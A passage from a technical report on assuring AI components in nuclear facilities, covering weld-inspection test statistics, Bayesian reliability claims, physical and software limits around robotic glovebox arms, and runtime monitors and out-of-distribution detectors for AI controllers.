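The weld developers cannot yet measure the false-alarm rate with their own data. According to ONR, they trained and tested the models on images of each type of defect, with no "normal" images in either set. A model could learn from any sound metal visible around a defect, but a film of a completely sound weld may contain scratches or harmless variations in thickness that the model has never had to distinguish from defects. This gap is easier to fill than a shortage of defects because sound welds are common. If a model raised no false alarms on 299 independent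 films of sound welds, that would support a claim that its false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100.

Most classifiers produce a score, and developers choose the threshold above which the model reports a defect. Lowering the threshold catches more defects but raises more false alarms. Suppose a site has 10,000 films, of which 100 show actionable defects. At one threshold the model detects 90% of the defects and raises false alarms on 2% of the sound films, so it misses 10 defects and sends 288 films for review. At a lower threshold it detects 98% and raises false alarms on 10%, so it misses 2 defects and sends 1,088 films for review. ONR advises dutyholders to consider this balance when they write the requirements, since false alarms take time to review and misses create safety risks.

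Accuracy can be misleading when defects are rare. A model that cleared all 10,000 films would be 99% accurate but would miss every defect. Recall and precision, which suppliers often report, are more useful. Recall is the share of defects that the model finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. In the example, lowering the alarm threshold raises recall from 90% to 98% but cuts precision from 31% to 9%. The developers should fix the threshold before the final test, because tuning it on the test films would inflate the results.

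The waste-sorting application in the same trial shows why a safety case may need to treat false alarms and missed items differently. An AI component picks out specific items by sight, and a conventional gamma detector then checks their radioactivity. The detector can correct a false alarm, but as ONR describes the process, it would not check an item the AI had missed. The existing manual process has sent no waste to the wrong place, and the developers want to keep that record. The AI currently detects about 80% of items, so something else would have to catch the rest.

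How reliable the 80% figure is depends on how many items were tested, which ONR does not give. Finding 80 items out of 100 would support a detection rate of at least 72% at 95% confidence, while finding 8 out of 10 would support only 49%. Similarly, a manual record of a thousand items without an error would show only that the error rate is likely to be below about 0.3%.

### Scarce defects and synthetic data

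High manufacturing standards make real weld defects scarce. If one film in 200 shows an actionable defect, a dutyholder needs about 5,800 films to collect 29 defects and about 60,000 to collect 299. Training also uses some of the films that show defects. ONR suggests deciding at the start of a project whether data from other applications, or synthetic data, would be suitable. Engineers can also make test welds with deliberate flaws.

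A program that draws pores onto radiographs of sound welds could produce thousands of test images with known answers. But the images would share the program's assumptions about what a pore looks like. If its pores were too round or too sharp, the model could find them in 2,995 images and still miss many real defects. Adelard notes that even the most detailed simulations simplify reality, and that people have little understanding of how small differences in data affect a model. It suggests that simulated data could supplement other sources. One sensible approach is to use synthetic defects mainly for training and save as many real ones as possible for the final test.

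In a project on waste sludge, an AI component would estimate how runny the sludge is from video of falling drops and recommend how far an operator should fill a storage skip. The developers will probably create their training data by dropping materials with known flow properties on a test rig. This would give them a reliable correct answer for each video, but they would still have to show that the rig's materials, cameras and lighting are close enough to those in the plant.

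The preliminary objective for the sludge model is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. This is stricter than an overall accuracy of two-thirds. If each drop had a two-thirds chance of being right, only 74% of sets would contain at least two correct results. To reach 99% of sets, the model would have to characterise about 94% of individual drops correctly. Both figures assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful for three drops of the same sludge in front of the same camera.

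### Why sampling cleared films is slow

The periodic review of cleared films in the weld trial could reveal misses that the original test did not, but only slowly. In the example with 10,000 films, a model with 90% detection would leave 10 actionable defects among the cleared films, or about one in every 1,000. If a radiographer reviewed a random 5% of those films, the sample would contain an average of 0.5 missed defects, with a 60% chance of containing none.

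If detection then fell to 80%, the expected number of missed defects in the sample would rise from 0.5 to 1. A radiographer who found one missed defect, or none, could not tell which of the two models the site had. To have a 95% chance of finding even one miss at the original rate, the radiographer would have to review about 3,000 cleared films. With 5% of cleared films reviewed, the AI would have to clear 60,000 to provide that many. It would take longer if the radiographer also missed some defects.

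Sampling can reveal a severe failure, such as a model that starts clearing half of the defective films, much sooner than a smaller change. To detect smaller changes, the dutyholder could review all films during an early phase, or regularly mix in new films with known defects. Rerunning the same films would mainly check the scanner and computer, because the models are static. Reviewing the films that scored just below the threshold may find more misses than random sampling, but it cannot by itself give an unbiased estimate of the miss rate.

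### The dispute over numerical claims

In the 2023 trial, the group discussing the robotic glovebox concluded that a safety case could not at present give a reliability figure for an AI component, and that assigning numbers could encourage the wrong behaviour. For instance, a developer might choose easy test images to reach the required figure, or a site might remove other protection because the figure looked good enough. ONR and the Environment Agency consider rigorous testing essential but say it may not be enough to support a reliability claim. The overall uncertainty about an AI component could be impossible to determine, so where failure would have significant consequences, they advise assuming that the component will fail.

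The group linked its conclusion to the failed attempts to give AI a safety integrity level (SIL). The weld target happens to match the 1 in 10 figure for SIL 1, but finding 29 defects out of 29 would not qualify the model for that level. The standard requires certain specification and design methods, and the tests don't show that the model's makers used them.

Adelard similarly concluded in 2026 that an AI component cannot feasibly be made as reliable as conventional software at present, because for all but the simplest applications nobody can fully define the correct behaviour or test enough of the possible inputs. Engineers testing conventional software often concentrate on boundary values, such as temperatures just above and below a shutdown limit, and infer what happens in between. They may be unable to identify the boundaries for an AI model, and models have failed far from any expected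 boundary.

This is a strong argument against claiming that a model is right for every input or that its failure rate is extremely low, but a weaker one against a modest statistical claim. Random testing estimates the average failure rate over a defined mix of inputs, however erratic the model may be. It does not require anyone to infer the output for one photograph from the output for another. If a dutyholder can obtain a representative sample and reliable answers, 29 or 299 tests provide as much evidence for an AI as for any other program.

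The weld trial is consistent with this narrower use of numbers. It sets a detection target for AI within a process that ONR says should have several independent levels of protection. A dutyholder can use a figure of 90% to compare the AI with a human inspector. But the figure would be a poor basis for removing the other levels of protection, especially if the test set did not represent the welds on site.

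### Weighting the results by operating conditions

Some researchers think numerical claims for AI are possible and necessary. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a method for estimating the probability that a trained classifier will misclassify a random input. The method combines an operational profile, which describes how often different inputs will occur in use, with evidence about how the model responds to small changes in those inputs.

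The value of the profile is easiest to see with large groups of inputs. Suppose 90% of a site's drums are indoors and 10% are outdoors, and the corrosion model fails on 1% of the indoor drums and 5% of the outdoor ones. Its overall failure rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%.

A test set with equal numbers of each would give 3%. The weighted figure applies to this site, but a site with more outdoor drums would need a different figure for the same model.

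Dong and colleagues apply the idea to much smaller regions of similar inputs, and estimate the proportion of inputs in each region that the model misclassifies. Formal verification instead tries to prove that a region contains no errors. They argue that such proof is rarely achievable for a whole model and often unnecessary, since every practical application has some acceptable level of risk. They carried out case studies with simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

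The method could make better use of a limited test set, because it adds evidence about inputs close to the tested ones. It still needs a credible profile and the right answer for each region. Site staff may know what proportion of their drums are outdoors, but they will find it much harder to estimate how often every combination of rust, shadow, dirt and camera angle will occur. The researchers identify inherent difficulties in assessing the reliability of machine learning, but their calculation makes the assumptions explicit, so an assessor can at least challenge them.

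### Conservative Bayesian inference

The simple test formula leaves out anything known before the tests. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a statement of how likely different failure rates are, and updates it with the test results. A full prior has to cover every possible failure rate, and an assessor rarely has the evidence for that. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the parts of the prior that the assessor can justify, and uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the method's purpose as preventing dangerously optimistic claims.

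Suppose an assessor has confidence *a* that a model's failure rate is no higher than a target *t*, and the safety case needs a less demanding limit *b*. The most pessimistic possibility is that an acceptable model fails at exactly the rate *t*, while an unacceptable one is only just worse than *b*. After *n* tests without a failure, a result in Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper gives the minimum confidence that the failure rate is within *b*:

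*a*(1 − *t*)<sup>*n*</sup> / [ *a*(1 − *t*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup> ].

With a target of 1 in 1,000 and a limit of 1 in 100, the number of tests needed to reach 95% depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Confidence in the target before testing | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 70% | 232 |
| 90% | 83 |

The simple formula requires 299 tests for the same limit, although its 95% means something different. Strong earlier evidence can therefore save a lot of testing. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing the starting confidence on independent tests, robustness analysis, development quality and experience with comparable systems. They also point out that nuclear risk assessments have used formal methods for turning expert judgement into probabilities.

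Justifying that confidence may be the hardest step for AI. Production excellence is a natural source of it for conventional software, but evidence of good development is less informative about how a trained model behaves. An assessor who assumes 90% without good grounds is relying on opinion in place of more than 200 tests.

A prior that looks neutral can also be optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare conservative priors with one that treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With the latter, after *k* successes and no failures, the probability that the next *m* demands will also succeed is

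(*k* + 1) / (*k* + *m* + 1).

Under a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 successes give a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will succeed. Conservative priors that keep only part of these starting beliefs require about 39,000 to 47,000 successes for the same claim. If one demand fails, the claim requires 9,229 demands in total under the equal-likelihood prior, and about 52,000 to 63,000 under the conservative ones. If the starting beliefs are too vague, no number of later successes can support the claim after a failure.

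The same paper cites an earlier finding that, after developers correct a fault, it is more conservative to keep the full record and assume the correction made no difference than to start counting again. This approach suits a small repair to conventional software, but after an AI model is retrained, its earlier successes may no longer be relevant.

The record should also show whether each failure was a false alarm or a miss. In Salako and Muhammad's 2026 vehicle example, an assessor who knew only that one failure had occurred would ask for about 10<sup>10</sup> further successes to restore confidence. An assessor who knew the failure's type, and analysed the two types separately, could need about 10<sup>13</sup>. With weaker starting evidence, no number would be enough. This is because the assessor could not rule out that good models almost never make that type of error, in which case a single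 example would be strong evidence of a bad model. The calculation is illustrative and uses far stricter targets than weld inspection, but a weld dutyholder can avoid the problem with little effort by recording the type of every error.

Conservative inference does not remove the need for independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests* and a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), extend the method to tests that may be related. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect. In the 2026 calculations, when the assessor had any doubt about independence, a long run of successes first raised confidence and then gradually lowered it towards zero. A very long run may mean only that easy conditions have persisted. For a corrosion model, another thousand photographs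 from the same well-lit store could add less support than a much smaller number spread across different buildings, cameras and seasons.

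## Limits that hold whatever the AI does

If a dutyholder can make only modest claims about how often an AI component is right, it can design the rest of the system so that safety doesn't depend on the AI. Participants in the 2023 trial called the additions that do this "wraparounds". The wraparound is everything around the AI component that prevents, detects or limits the harm its failure could cause. It may include monitors, which detect problems and respond. But a steel wall, or a stop that prevents a valve from opening more than halfway, limits what the AI can do even if nobody notices a problem.

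### Assuming that the AI will fail

Where failure could have significant consequences, ONR and the Environment Agency advise assuming that the AI component will fail, which means setting its probability of failure to 1. This advice applies until methods for assessing the uncertainty in AI are developed. The assumption is for planning and does not imply that the AI will actually fail every time.

Suppose harm occurs only if the AI makes a dangerous mistake and an independent barrier then fails. If the AI made such a mistake on 1 task in 10 and the barrier failed 1 time in 1,000, harm would follow from 1 task in 10,000. Assuming that the AI makes a dangerous mistake on every task raises the result to 1 in 1,000. To get back to 1 in 10,000, the dutyholder has to reduce the barrier's failure rate to 1 in 10,000 or add a second independent barrier that fails no more than 1 time in 10. Further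 testing of the AI would not change this calculation.

The safety case therefore relies on parts that people can inspect. Engineers can check a wall against its drawings and test it under load, and they can read all of a short conventional program. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that conventional limits on an AI's inputs and outputs may allow a dutyholder to trust the architecture of the wider system instead of the AI. A supplier's refusal to share the AI's code then matters less, because the safety case does not depend on that code.

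ONR took a similar view in April 2026. It said research had not found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but had found that dutyholders could use AI successfully alongside other technology in many nuclear applications.

Besides setting the AI's probability of failure to 1, analysts have to assume that it produces the most harmful output it can, at the worst moment, and perhaps repeatedly. The probability alone does not specify how the AI fails, and some failures, such as a robot arm freezing, are probably harmless.

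### The robotic glovebox

A glovebox is a sealed container in which workers handle radioactive material through gloves fixed to its wall. *Robot Assisted Glovebox Teleoperation for Nuclear Industry*, a paper from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, reports that punctured gloves have given workers lifetime doses of radiation.

In *Robotics Safety Philosophy*, Wallwork and Ross (2019) of AWE, which makes the UK's nuclear warheads, estimated the radiation doses that glovebox faults could cause if nothing limited their effects. A worker at the box could receive 0.1 to 0.2 millisieverts (mSv) from a contaminated wound, 20 to 350 mSv from breathing in released material, 18,800 mSv from an explosion of the containment, and 11.3 million mSv from a criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction. UK law normally limits a radiation worker's dose to 20 mSv a year. A remote operator would receive no dose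 from a wound or a release, and about 100 mSv from a criticality.

Using a robot removes most of the danger to the worker, but it puts a powerful machine inside the containment box. The 2023 trial covered two ways of controlling it. In one, a person moves the arms remotely and the AI pushes back through the hand controls when a collision is likely. In the other, the AI carries out the whole task while a person supervises from a distance. If analysts assume the AI will fail, both methods have the same worst case, in which an arm strikes or presses on the box with its full force.

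In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE*, Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024) describe part of a trial safety case they wrote for a glovebox with two robot arms and cameras that locate objects. In one scenario, an arm carrying an object continues along its path even though its own mounting frame is in the way. The arm damages the frame and breaches the containment.

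They responded by requiring the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame. This could depend partly on the AI that interprets the camera images, so the dutyholder would have to show that the AI rarely overlooks the frame. A research project at the University of York relied even more on AI. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes an arm that learned its movements by trial and error, mostly in simulation. The project's safety analysis made the autonomous system fully responsible for safety, including keeping the glovebox intact.

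Participants in the 2023 trial instead focused mainly on the glovebox. The key change they identified was to replace it with a containment that could withstand every postulated fault force from the arm. Engineers would have to list the ways the arm could load the containment, such as a full-speed collision, a steady push, a dropped object, or two arms pushing together. They would calculate the largest force in each case, then design and test the walls, windows and seals to withstand it.

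These forces have limits that do not depend on the AI. The arm that AWE was developing weighs 30 kg and can carry 14 kg. If no part of it or its load could move faster than 1 metre per second, the energy of a collision could not exceed

½ × 44 × 1<sup>2</sup> = 22 joules.

At a quarter of that speed, the limit would be about 1.4 joules. The calculation must also include the force of the motors, which may keep pushing after contact. Tools make the problem harder because they concentrate the force. A push of 200 newtons through a pad of 20 square centimetres creates a pressure of 0.1 megapascals, but through a tip of 1 square millimetre it creates 200 megapascals, or 2,000 times as much.

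The engineers' evidence that the containment is strong enough still holds when the AI is updated, but not when the arm is made stronger or the tool sharper.

### Weaker arms, stops and checks

The trial also considered weaker arms, ways of preventing contact with the containment, and conventional checks of the arm's movements. Wallwork and Ross add mechanical stops, force sensors in the joints, and limits on speed and force. These options require different evidence:

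| Limit | What the dutyholder must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strong containment | The walls, windows and seals withstand the largest fault force | Usually needs a new box |
| Weaker arm | The motors cannot exceed a stated force, even after a control fault | The arm may be unable to lift or cut what it needs to |
| Mechanical stops | The stops hold at full force and keep every part of the arm away from the walls | They shrink the working area, and a long tool may reach past them |
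| Speed and force limits in the arm's controller | The controller and its sensors work independently of the AI | They can fail, or somebody can change the settings |
| Contact switches that cut the power | The switches detect contact and the arm stops in time | The arm may do damage before it stops |
| Conventional check of each movement | The program knows where the arm and its load are, and can block a movement | It may have the wrong dimensions for a tool |

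Participants suggested checking movements "on a vector-by-vector basis", meaning one short step at a time. If the AI issued a command to move the arm 5 cm to the left, a conventional program could calculate the space the arm and its load would pass through, and allow the movement only if that space was clear of the walls. The program could be much simpler than the AI because it would not need to assess whether moving left was sensible.

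Passive barriers such as a strong wall, a weak motor or a mechanical stop work without detecting anything, while active guards such as controller limits, contact switches and movement checks have to operate at the right moment. Wallwork and Ross would treat all the safety systems within the robot as extra protection. Their main control is to keep people out of the area during remote operation, using interlocks, sensors and procedures. This protects workers from a release however the arm behaves, although somebody may later have to clean it up.

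### How reliable an active guard must be

Suppose a safety case allows one breach in 10,000 years, and the arm can breach the containment unless an active guard stops it. If the AI attempts an unsafe movement *d* times a year, and *q* is the guard's probability of failure on demand, the number of breaches a year is

*d* × *q*.

The yearly number of demands on the guard, *d*, multiplied by the probability that the guard fails on a demand, *q*, must not exceed 0.0001. If the AI calls on the guard once in ten years, *d* is 0.1 and *q* can be up to 0.001, or 1 failure in 1,000 demands. This is the figure required at Sizewell B, and 2,995 tests without a failure would support it at 95% confidence.

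If the dutyholder assumes that the AI will fail, it cannot take credit for such a low demand rate. The AI might attempt an unsafe movement at any moment, so a breach could follow almost as soon as the guard failed in a way that let the movement through. The guard could therefore fail dangerously only once in 10,000 years, which is

10,000 × 8,760 = 87.6 million hours,

or roughly once in 100 million hours. To support this figure at 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 30,000 years of guard operation without a dangerous failure. They would have to rely mainly on analysis of a simple design and failure data for its parts.

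The two requirements can be compared if staff test the guard once a year. A dangerous failure would then stay hidden for six months on average, so *q* is about half the guard's yearly rate of dangerous failure. A *q* of 0.001 allows one such failure in 500 years, which is 20 times less demanding than one in 10,000 years. Annual tests give little protection when the guard is under constant demand, because the breach would probably happen before the next test.

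The dutyholder can ease the requirement on the guard without trusting the AI. If the dutyholder cuts all power to the arm except for ten hours a week, and staff test the guard at the start of each session, only failures during those 520 hours a year matter. The guard would then meet the requirement if it failed dangerously no more than once in 5.2 million hours of operation. Passive barriers can also reduce the number of movements that the guard has to stop.

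Evidence about the AI itself would take much longer to collect. Showing at 95% confidence that it attempts an unsafe movement no more than once in ten years would require about 30 years of operation without an attempt, or three years with ten identical arms in representative conditions.

Even with a very reliable guard, a safety case may need some claim about the AI's behaviour. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, discuss a hypothetical robot that surveys a nuclear waste storage pond. Whiskers around the robot press switches when they touch something, and the switches cut power to the propellers. This guard is simple enough to support a claim about its reliability. But frequent contact would wear out the parts and might encourage operators to ignore or disable the guard. The safety case therefore needs at least a minimal claim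 that the robot will not trigger the guard too often.

The calculation assumes that the guard is independent of the AI, that it can stop the arm in time, and that the arm is the only cause of a breach. Its most important assumption is that the guard covers every unsafe action. If the guard recognised only 99% of unsafe movements, and the AI attempted one in ten years, the number of breaches a year would be

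0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0011,

or about one in 900 years. This is 11 times the target, and a guard that never failed on the movements it recognised would improve the figure only to one in 1,000 years. If the AI could attempt any movement at any moment, the first one outside the guard's coverage might come on the first day.

### Limits on outputs

The same approach works for AI that controls a process. Adelard describes three sources of limits. The design of the AI component may allow only a fixed range of values. Conventional software or hardware may cap the output before it reaches the equipment. Or the equipment itself may have a physical limit, such as the maximum flow a valve can pass.

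The dutyholder then has to show that every combination of permitted outputs is safe. Suppose an AI sets a heater between 0 and 10 kilowatts and a water flow between 0.1 and 1 kilogram per second, and the water must not warm by more than 20°C. The temperature rise is

heater power / (4.2 × flow).

At full power and minimum flow, the water warms by 23.8°C, which exceeds the limit even though each setting is permitted. Capping the heater at 8.4 kilowatts keeps every combination within the limit, but it rules out full power at full flow, which would warm the water by only 2.4°C. A conventional program could allow more power when the flow is higher, but the safety case would then depend on the flow meter as well as the cap.

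Limiting each value to a permitted range may not be enough if the AI can switch quickly between the extremes. Adelard warns that AI outputs can oscillate even when the input is almost constant. Repeated heating and cooling could damage equipment even if the temperature stays within its permitted range, so the wraparound may also have to limit how quickly the settings can change.

When an AI only analyses records, the dutyholder may be able to keep it completely separate from the safety functions. It could receive plant data through a one-way link and have no means of sending commands. For a robot, Anderson and Dennis want the guard to be separate from the robot's control system, sensors and motors. If the AI and the guard used the same camera, a dirty lens could disable both. The guard also needs physical separation, because a robot arm could break any of its cables within reach.

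### Hazards that nobody foresaw

A strong containment prevents a breach from any collision within its design limits, including collisions nobody thought of, whereas a list of forbidden movements protects only against the movements on it.

But the wall does not prevent other kinds of harm. Notes from the 2023 trial raise the possibility that a robot might be strong enough to change the form of nuclear material, or might introduce a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons and can make a chain reaction easier to sustain. The arm could cause a criticality without touching the wall. The dutyholder could guard against this by keeping too little fissile material in the box to become critical in any arrangement, but only if somebody had recognised the hazard.

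Mulvana and colleagues identified another hazard that a wall would not prevent. If the arm grasped a radioactive object with the wrong gripper, it could spread contamination inside the box. They also knew that passing objects out of the glovebox would be hazardous, but set that task aside because they did not think current technology could do it autonomously. A containment is easier to justify if a robot does not have to open it.

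Their method had no systematic way to confirm that they had considered every relevant condition, so they relied on peer review. They also limited the analysis to four uses of the robot because examining every use would have taken too long. The wraparound makes it easier to show that a known hazard is under control, but the dutyholder still has to show that its list of hazards is good enough.

### When limits are costly or hard to fit

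Tight limits can remove the reason for using AI. The whiskers on the pond robot stop it after contact, whereas an intelligent robot might steer around the obstacle. Anderson and Dennis suggest an alternative in which a controller follows written rules to steer the robot away, so that engineers can verify the rules mathematically. They did not think the software tools were ready to support this in a safety case.

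In some cases, the limits may show that AI is unnecessary. If only one sequence of movements is both safe and useful, a conventional program can carry it out. Mulvana and colleagues found that ordinary automation could easily replace many of the AI functions in their glovebox. They also expected a first safety case for AI to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance.

ONR and the Environment Agency acknowledge that some of these controls may be available only for new designs. Nuclear Engineering International's *Robotic arm passes glovebox test at Sellafield* reports that the site has hundreds of redundant gloveboxes, some up to 60 years old and in hard-to-reach places. Replacing them with stronger containments just to clean them out would defeat much of the purpose of the work.

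Engineers can fit a robot to an old glovebox. In 2023, engineers at Sellafield demonstrated a robotic arm inside a containment sleeve. As part of the same project, according to Sellafield Ltd's *World first demonstrates the future of nuclear clean-up is in safe hands*, they used a remotely controlled system in two existing gloveboxes and maintained full containment. People controlled that system, so the result does not show that the gloveboxes could withstand the worst an AI might do. A dutyholder with an old glovebox may have to use a weaker arm, fit mechanical stops and keep people out of the room.

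Assuming that the AI is certain to fail can also be too pessimistic. The Canadian, UK and US regulators say the risk of an AI damaging a glovebox may be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower radiation dose to workers, though they advise designers to plan for recovery from failures.

For example, suppose manual work at a glovebox gives a team a combined dose of 4 mSv a year, and cleaning up after a breach would give them 50 mSv. A robot could replace the manual work, but its guard fails dangerously once in ten years on average. If the AI constantly attempts unsafe movements, there will be a breach about every ten years and the average dose will be 5 mSv a year, which is worse than manual work. If the AI attempts an unsafe movement only once in ten years, and staff test the guard annually, there will be a breach about once in 200 years and the average dose will be 0.25 mSv a year.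 Assuming constant unsafe attempts would then keep people working at the glovebox even though the robot would reduce their dose.

With a better guard, the dutyholder may not need to establish how often the AI fails. If the guard failed dangerously only once in 500 years, the average dose would be 0.1 mSv a year even if the AI constantly attempted unsafe movements. Assuming that the AI will certainly fail therefore causes the least difficulty where good protection is affordable. Where good protection isn't affordable, as in some old gloveboxes, the dutyholder may have to argue that the AI removes larger risks than it adds, and will need evidence of how often it fails.

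## Monitors, voting and fallback when the AI goes wrong

A strong wall contains a robot arm without detecting anything, but many AI systems can't be physically contained. No barrier can stop a corrosion model from passing a rusty drum, or a diagnosis program from naming the wrong accident. For these systems, the wraparound needs monitors to detect errors and a plan for responding to them. It may also compare several models, in the hope that they will not all be wrong at once.

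### Inputs, internal signs and outputs

Adelard divides monitors into three kinds, according to what they watch.

**Environment monitors** check that the inputs and surroundings lie within the operating domain. A light meter beside a camera that photographs waste drums could stop the model from scoring photographs when a lamp fails. Participants in the 2023 trial thought it would be difficult to train an AI to recognise a failure of its own camera or lighting, so they wanted non-AI protection against such failures. But light is only one part of the domain, and no short list of measurements can define "drums like those in the training photographs". Adelard suggests using a narrower domain that conventional equipment can check, or changing the surroundings, for instance by adding lamps. A site could also restrict the model to inputs that the site has already tested, but it would lose much of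 the benefit of AI.

**Health monitors** check for signs of uncertainty inside the model. They may use the strength of its output signal, the confidence score it gives with each answer, or the stability of its answers. A health monitor for a program that diagnoses reactor accidents could repeat each diagnosis with slightly altered sensor readings and warn the operator if the answer switched between a coolant leak and a broken steam line.

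**Behaviour monitors** check outputs against safe bounds. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) describes one called a reference governor, which predicts whether a requested change in reactor power would break a limit and adjusts the request if so. In a demonstration, it intervened when a request would have pushed a temperature above its maximum. But the governor relied on an approximate model of the plant, and errors in that model during power changes still let the plant breach a limit.

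A single device, such as an interlock on the valves of a cooling system, can both restrict the AI's behaviour and keep the plant in the conditions the AI was built for.

### Where a monitor should act

Adelard describes the conditions a monitor has to distinguish as regions. Suppose an AI adjusts the flow of cooling water to a tank of liquid radioactive waste. Radioactive decay continuously heats the liquid, which must stay below 80°C. The developers tested the AI with liquid between 30°C and 65°C, and the site plans to run the tank between 40°C and 60°C.

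- The **safe region** is every condition in which the system causes no harm, here anything below 80°C. It comes from the hazard analysis.
- The **effective region** is where specifications and tests show that the AI works, here 30°C to 65°C. It comes from the supplier.
- The **operational envelope** is where the site expects to operate, here 40°C to 60°C. It should lie inside both of the others.

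At 70°C the tank is safe, but the AI has not been tested at that temperature. A monitor that checked only the 80°C safety limit would leave the AI in control, so Adelard wants monitors to intervene when either safety or effectiveness is in doubt. In a real system, both the safe region and the effective region have many dimensions, and the effective region may contain gaps where the AI fails even though it performed well in tests at surrounding points.

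The monitor also has to leave time for the response to work. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) separates the safe states from the recoverable ones, from which the fallback can still bring the system back without leaving the safe region. If the tank holds 10 tonnes, decay produces 50 kilowatts, and the liquid stores heat like water, then without cooling it warms by

50 / (10,000 × 4.2) ≈ 0.0012°C per second,

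or about 4.3°C an hour. If the backup cooling takes an hour to start, the monitor has to call for it before the liquid reaches 75.7°C. At 77°C the tank is still safe, but it is already too late to prevent a breach. If the thermometer might read 1°C low, the latest trigger point falls to 74.7°C.

A tank that held only 1 tonne and produced the same heat would warm by 43°C in that hour. The monitor would have to trigger the backup before the liquid passed 37°C, which is below its normal operating temperature, so no monitor could make such a slow backup adequate. The backup must also be able to undo what the AI has done, which here means removing more than 50 kilowatts to cool the tank back down.

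### How well detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs

Temperature is easy to monitor, but it is much harder to tell whether a photograph or a pattern of sensor readings differs in an important way from the training data. Researchers test detectors of such differences on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases. A common measure, the AUROC, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar case a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

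*Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) presents a detector called SCOPE and tests it on simulated nuclear accidents. Its network was trained on four families of accident: loss of coolant, steam generator tube rupture, and breaks in the main steam and feedwater lines. SCOPE compares new sensor readings with the most similar training examples, and rejects an accident as unfamiliar if even those are too different. It separated familiar from unfamiliar accidents with an AUROC of 0.88. With a target of no more than 5% false alarms, it wrongly rejected 3.8% of familiar accidents and caught just over 80% of unfamiliar ones.

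SCOPE did far worse than that average on one type of accident. Of the five unfamiliar families with enough simulated runs for a meaningful result, it rejected almost every run in four, typically after about 290 seconds, but only 8.8% of runs in the fifth, moderator dilution. In this accident the reactor's coolant slowly loses its ability to absorb neutrons, and the readings change so gradually that most of them look familiar. If SCOPE fails to reject an unfamiliar accident, the accident gets the name of a familiar one, so the operator would receive a wrong diagnosis with no warning.

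SCOPE controls false alarms by setting its threshold from a separate group of familiar accidents. If there are *m* of these, a new familiar accident has a 1 in (*m* + 1) chance of scoring higher than all of them, so a 1% limit on false alarms needs at least 99. SCOPE also adds a safety margin, which raised the minimum above the 142 runs available, so the detector rejected nothing at the 1% target. The method provides no guarantee about misses, and its guarantee on false alarms may not hold if sensor drift or operators' actions make real accidents differ from simulated ones.

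When unfamiliar accidents are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. If 10 of 1,000 accidents were unfamiliar, a detector with SCOPE's detection and false-alarm rates would catch about 8 of them and wrongly reject about 38 familiar ones, so fewer than one in five of its alarms would be correct.

Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, used a similar idea to decide when to trust an AI model that imitates MAAP, a conventional severe-accident simulation program. They measured how far the AI's predicted plant conditions lay from its training data over a simulated 72 hours, and sent the distant cases to MAAP. In 18 of 550 test scenarios, the AI's predictions were less accurate than a flat line at each reading's average. This check sent all 18 to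 MAAP, along with 330 others, and accepted the AI's predictions for the remaining 202.

The screen was much less useful for smaller errors. Across four trained versions of the model, an average of 8.8% of the accepted predictions still broke an engineering criterion for the temperature of the coolant leaving the core. The AUROC for detecting these errors was 0.58, not much better than guessing. Jeong and colleagues chose the threshold by comparing options on the same scenarios they used to test the screen, so the results may be worse on new ones.

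The best detector depends on what has changed. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests detectors for learned controllers and reports AUROCs from 0.39 to 0.93. A method based on errors in predicting the next state scored highest when a disturbance broke the usual correlations. When the system's dynamics changed, that method scored 0.83, while one based on features of the time series scored 0.92. A dutyholder cannot choose between them without knowing which kind of change to expect.

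Confidence scores are no more dependable. The SCOPE study compared detectors on the same network, and the best one based on the network's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.82. *probly* (2026) tested uncertainty methods on unfamiliar images, and evidential models, which learn to estimate how much evidence supports each answer, were among the worst. *GURU* (2026) points out that uncertainty estimates get worse when the data shift, which is when an independent check is needed most.

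Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs, and recommends examining in the hazard analysis what would happen if the monitors missed one. The nuclear results support this advice. Both detectors would be useful as an extra layer of protection, but a safety case that depended on SCOPE would not cover moderator dilution.

### Learned monitors and easy checks

SCOPE's weakness comes partly from how learned monitors work. It measures similarity using values from inside the network. If training has left the network insensitive to faint rust stains, photographs with and without a stain will produce nearly the same internal values, and a detector that uses those values can't reliably tell them apart. The same insensitivity can then cause both the model and the monitor to miss the stain.

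Training a separate network as the monitor avoids some of this, but the dutyholder then has two models to substantiate. If both learned from the same photographs, the same kinds of drum may be missing from their training. Adelard's route map suggests a compromise in which a deep network makes the decisions and a decision tree or a set of written rules can veto them. People can read and review the rules, but the rules will be cruder than the network. They may have to be limited to a simpler check, such as whether an action is safe, while the network chooses the best action.

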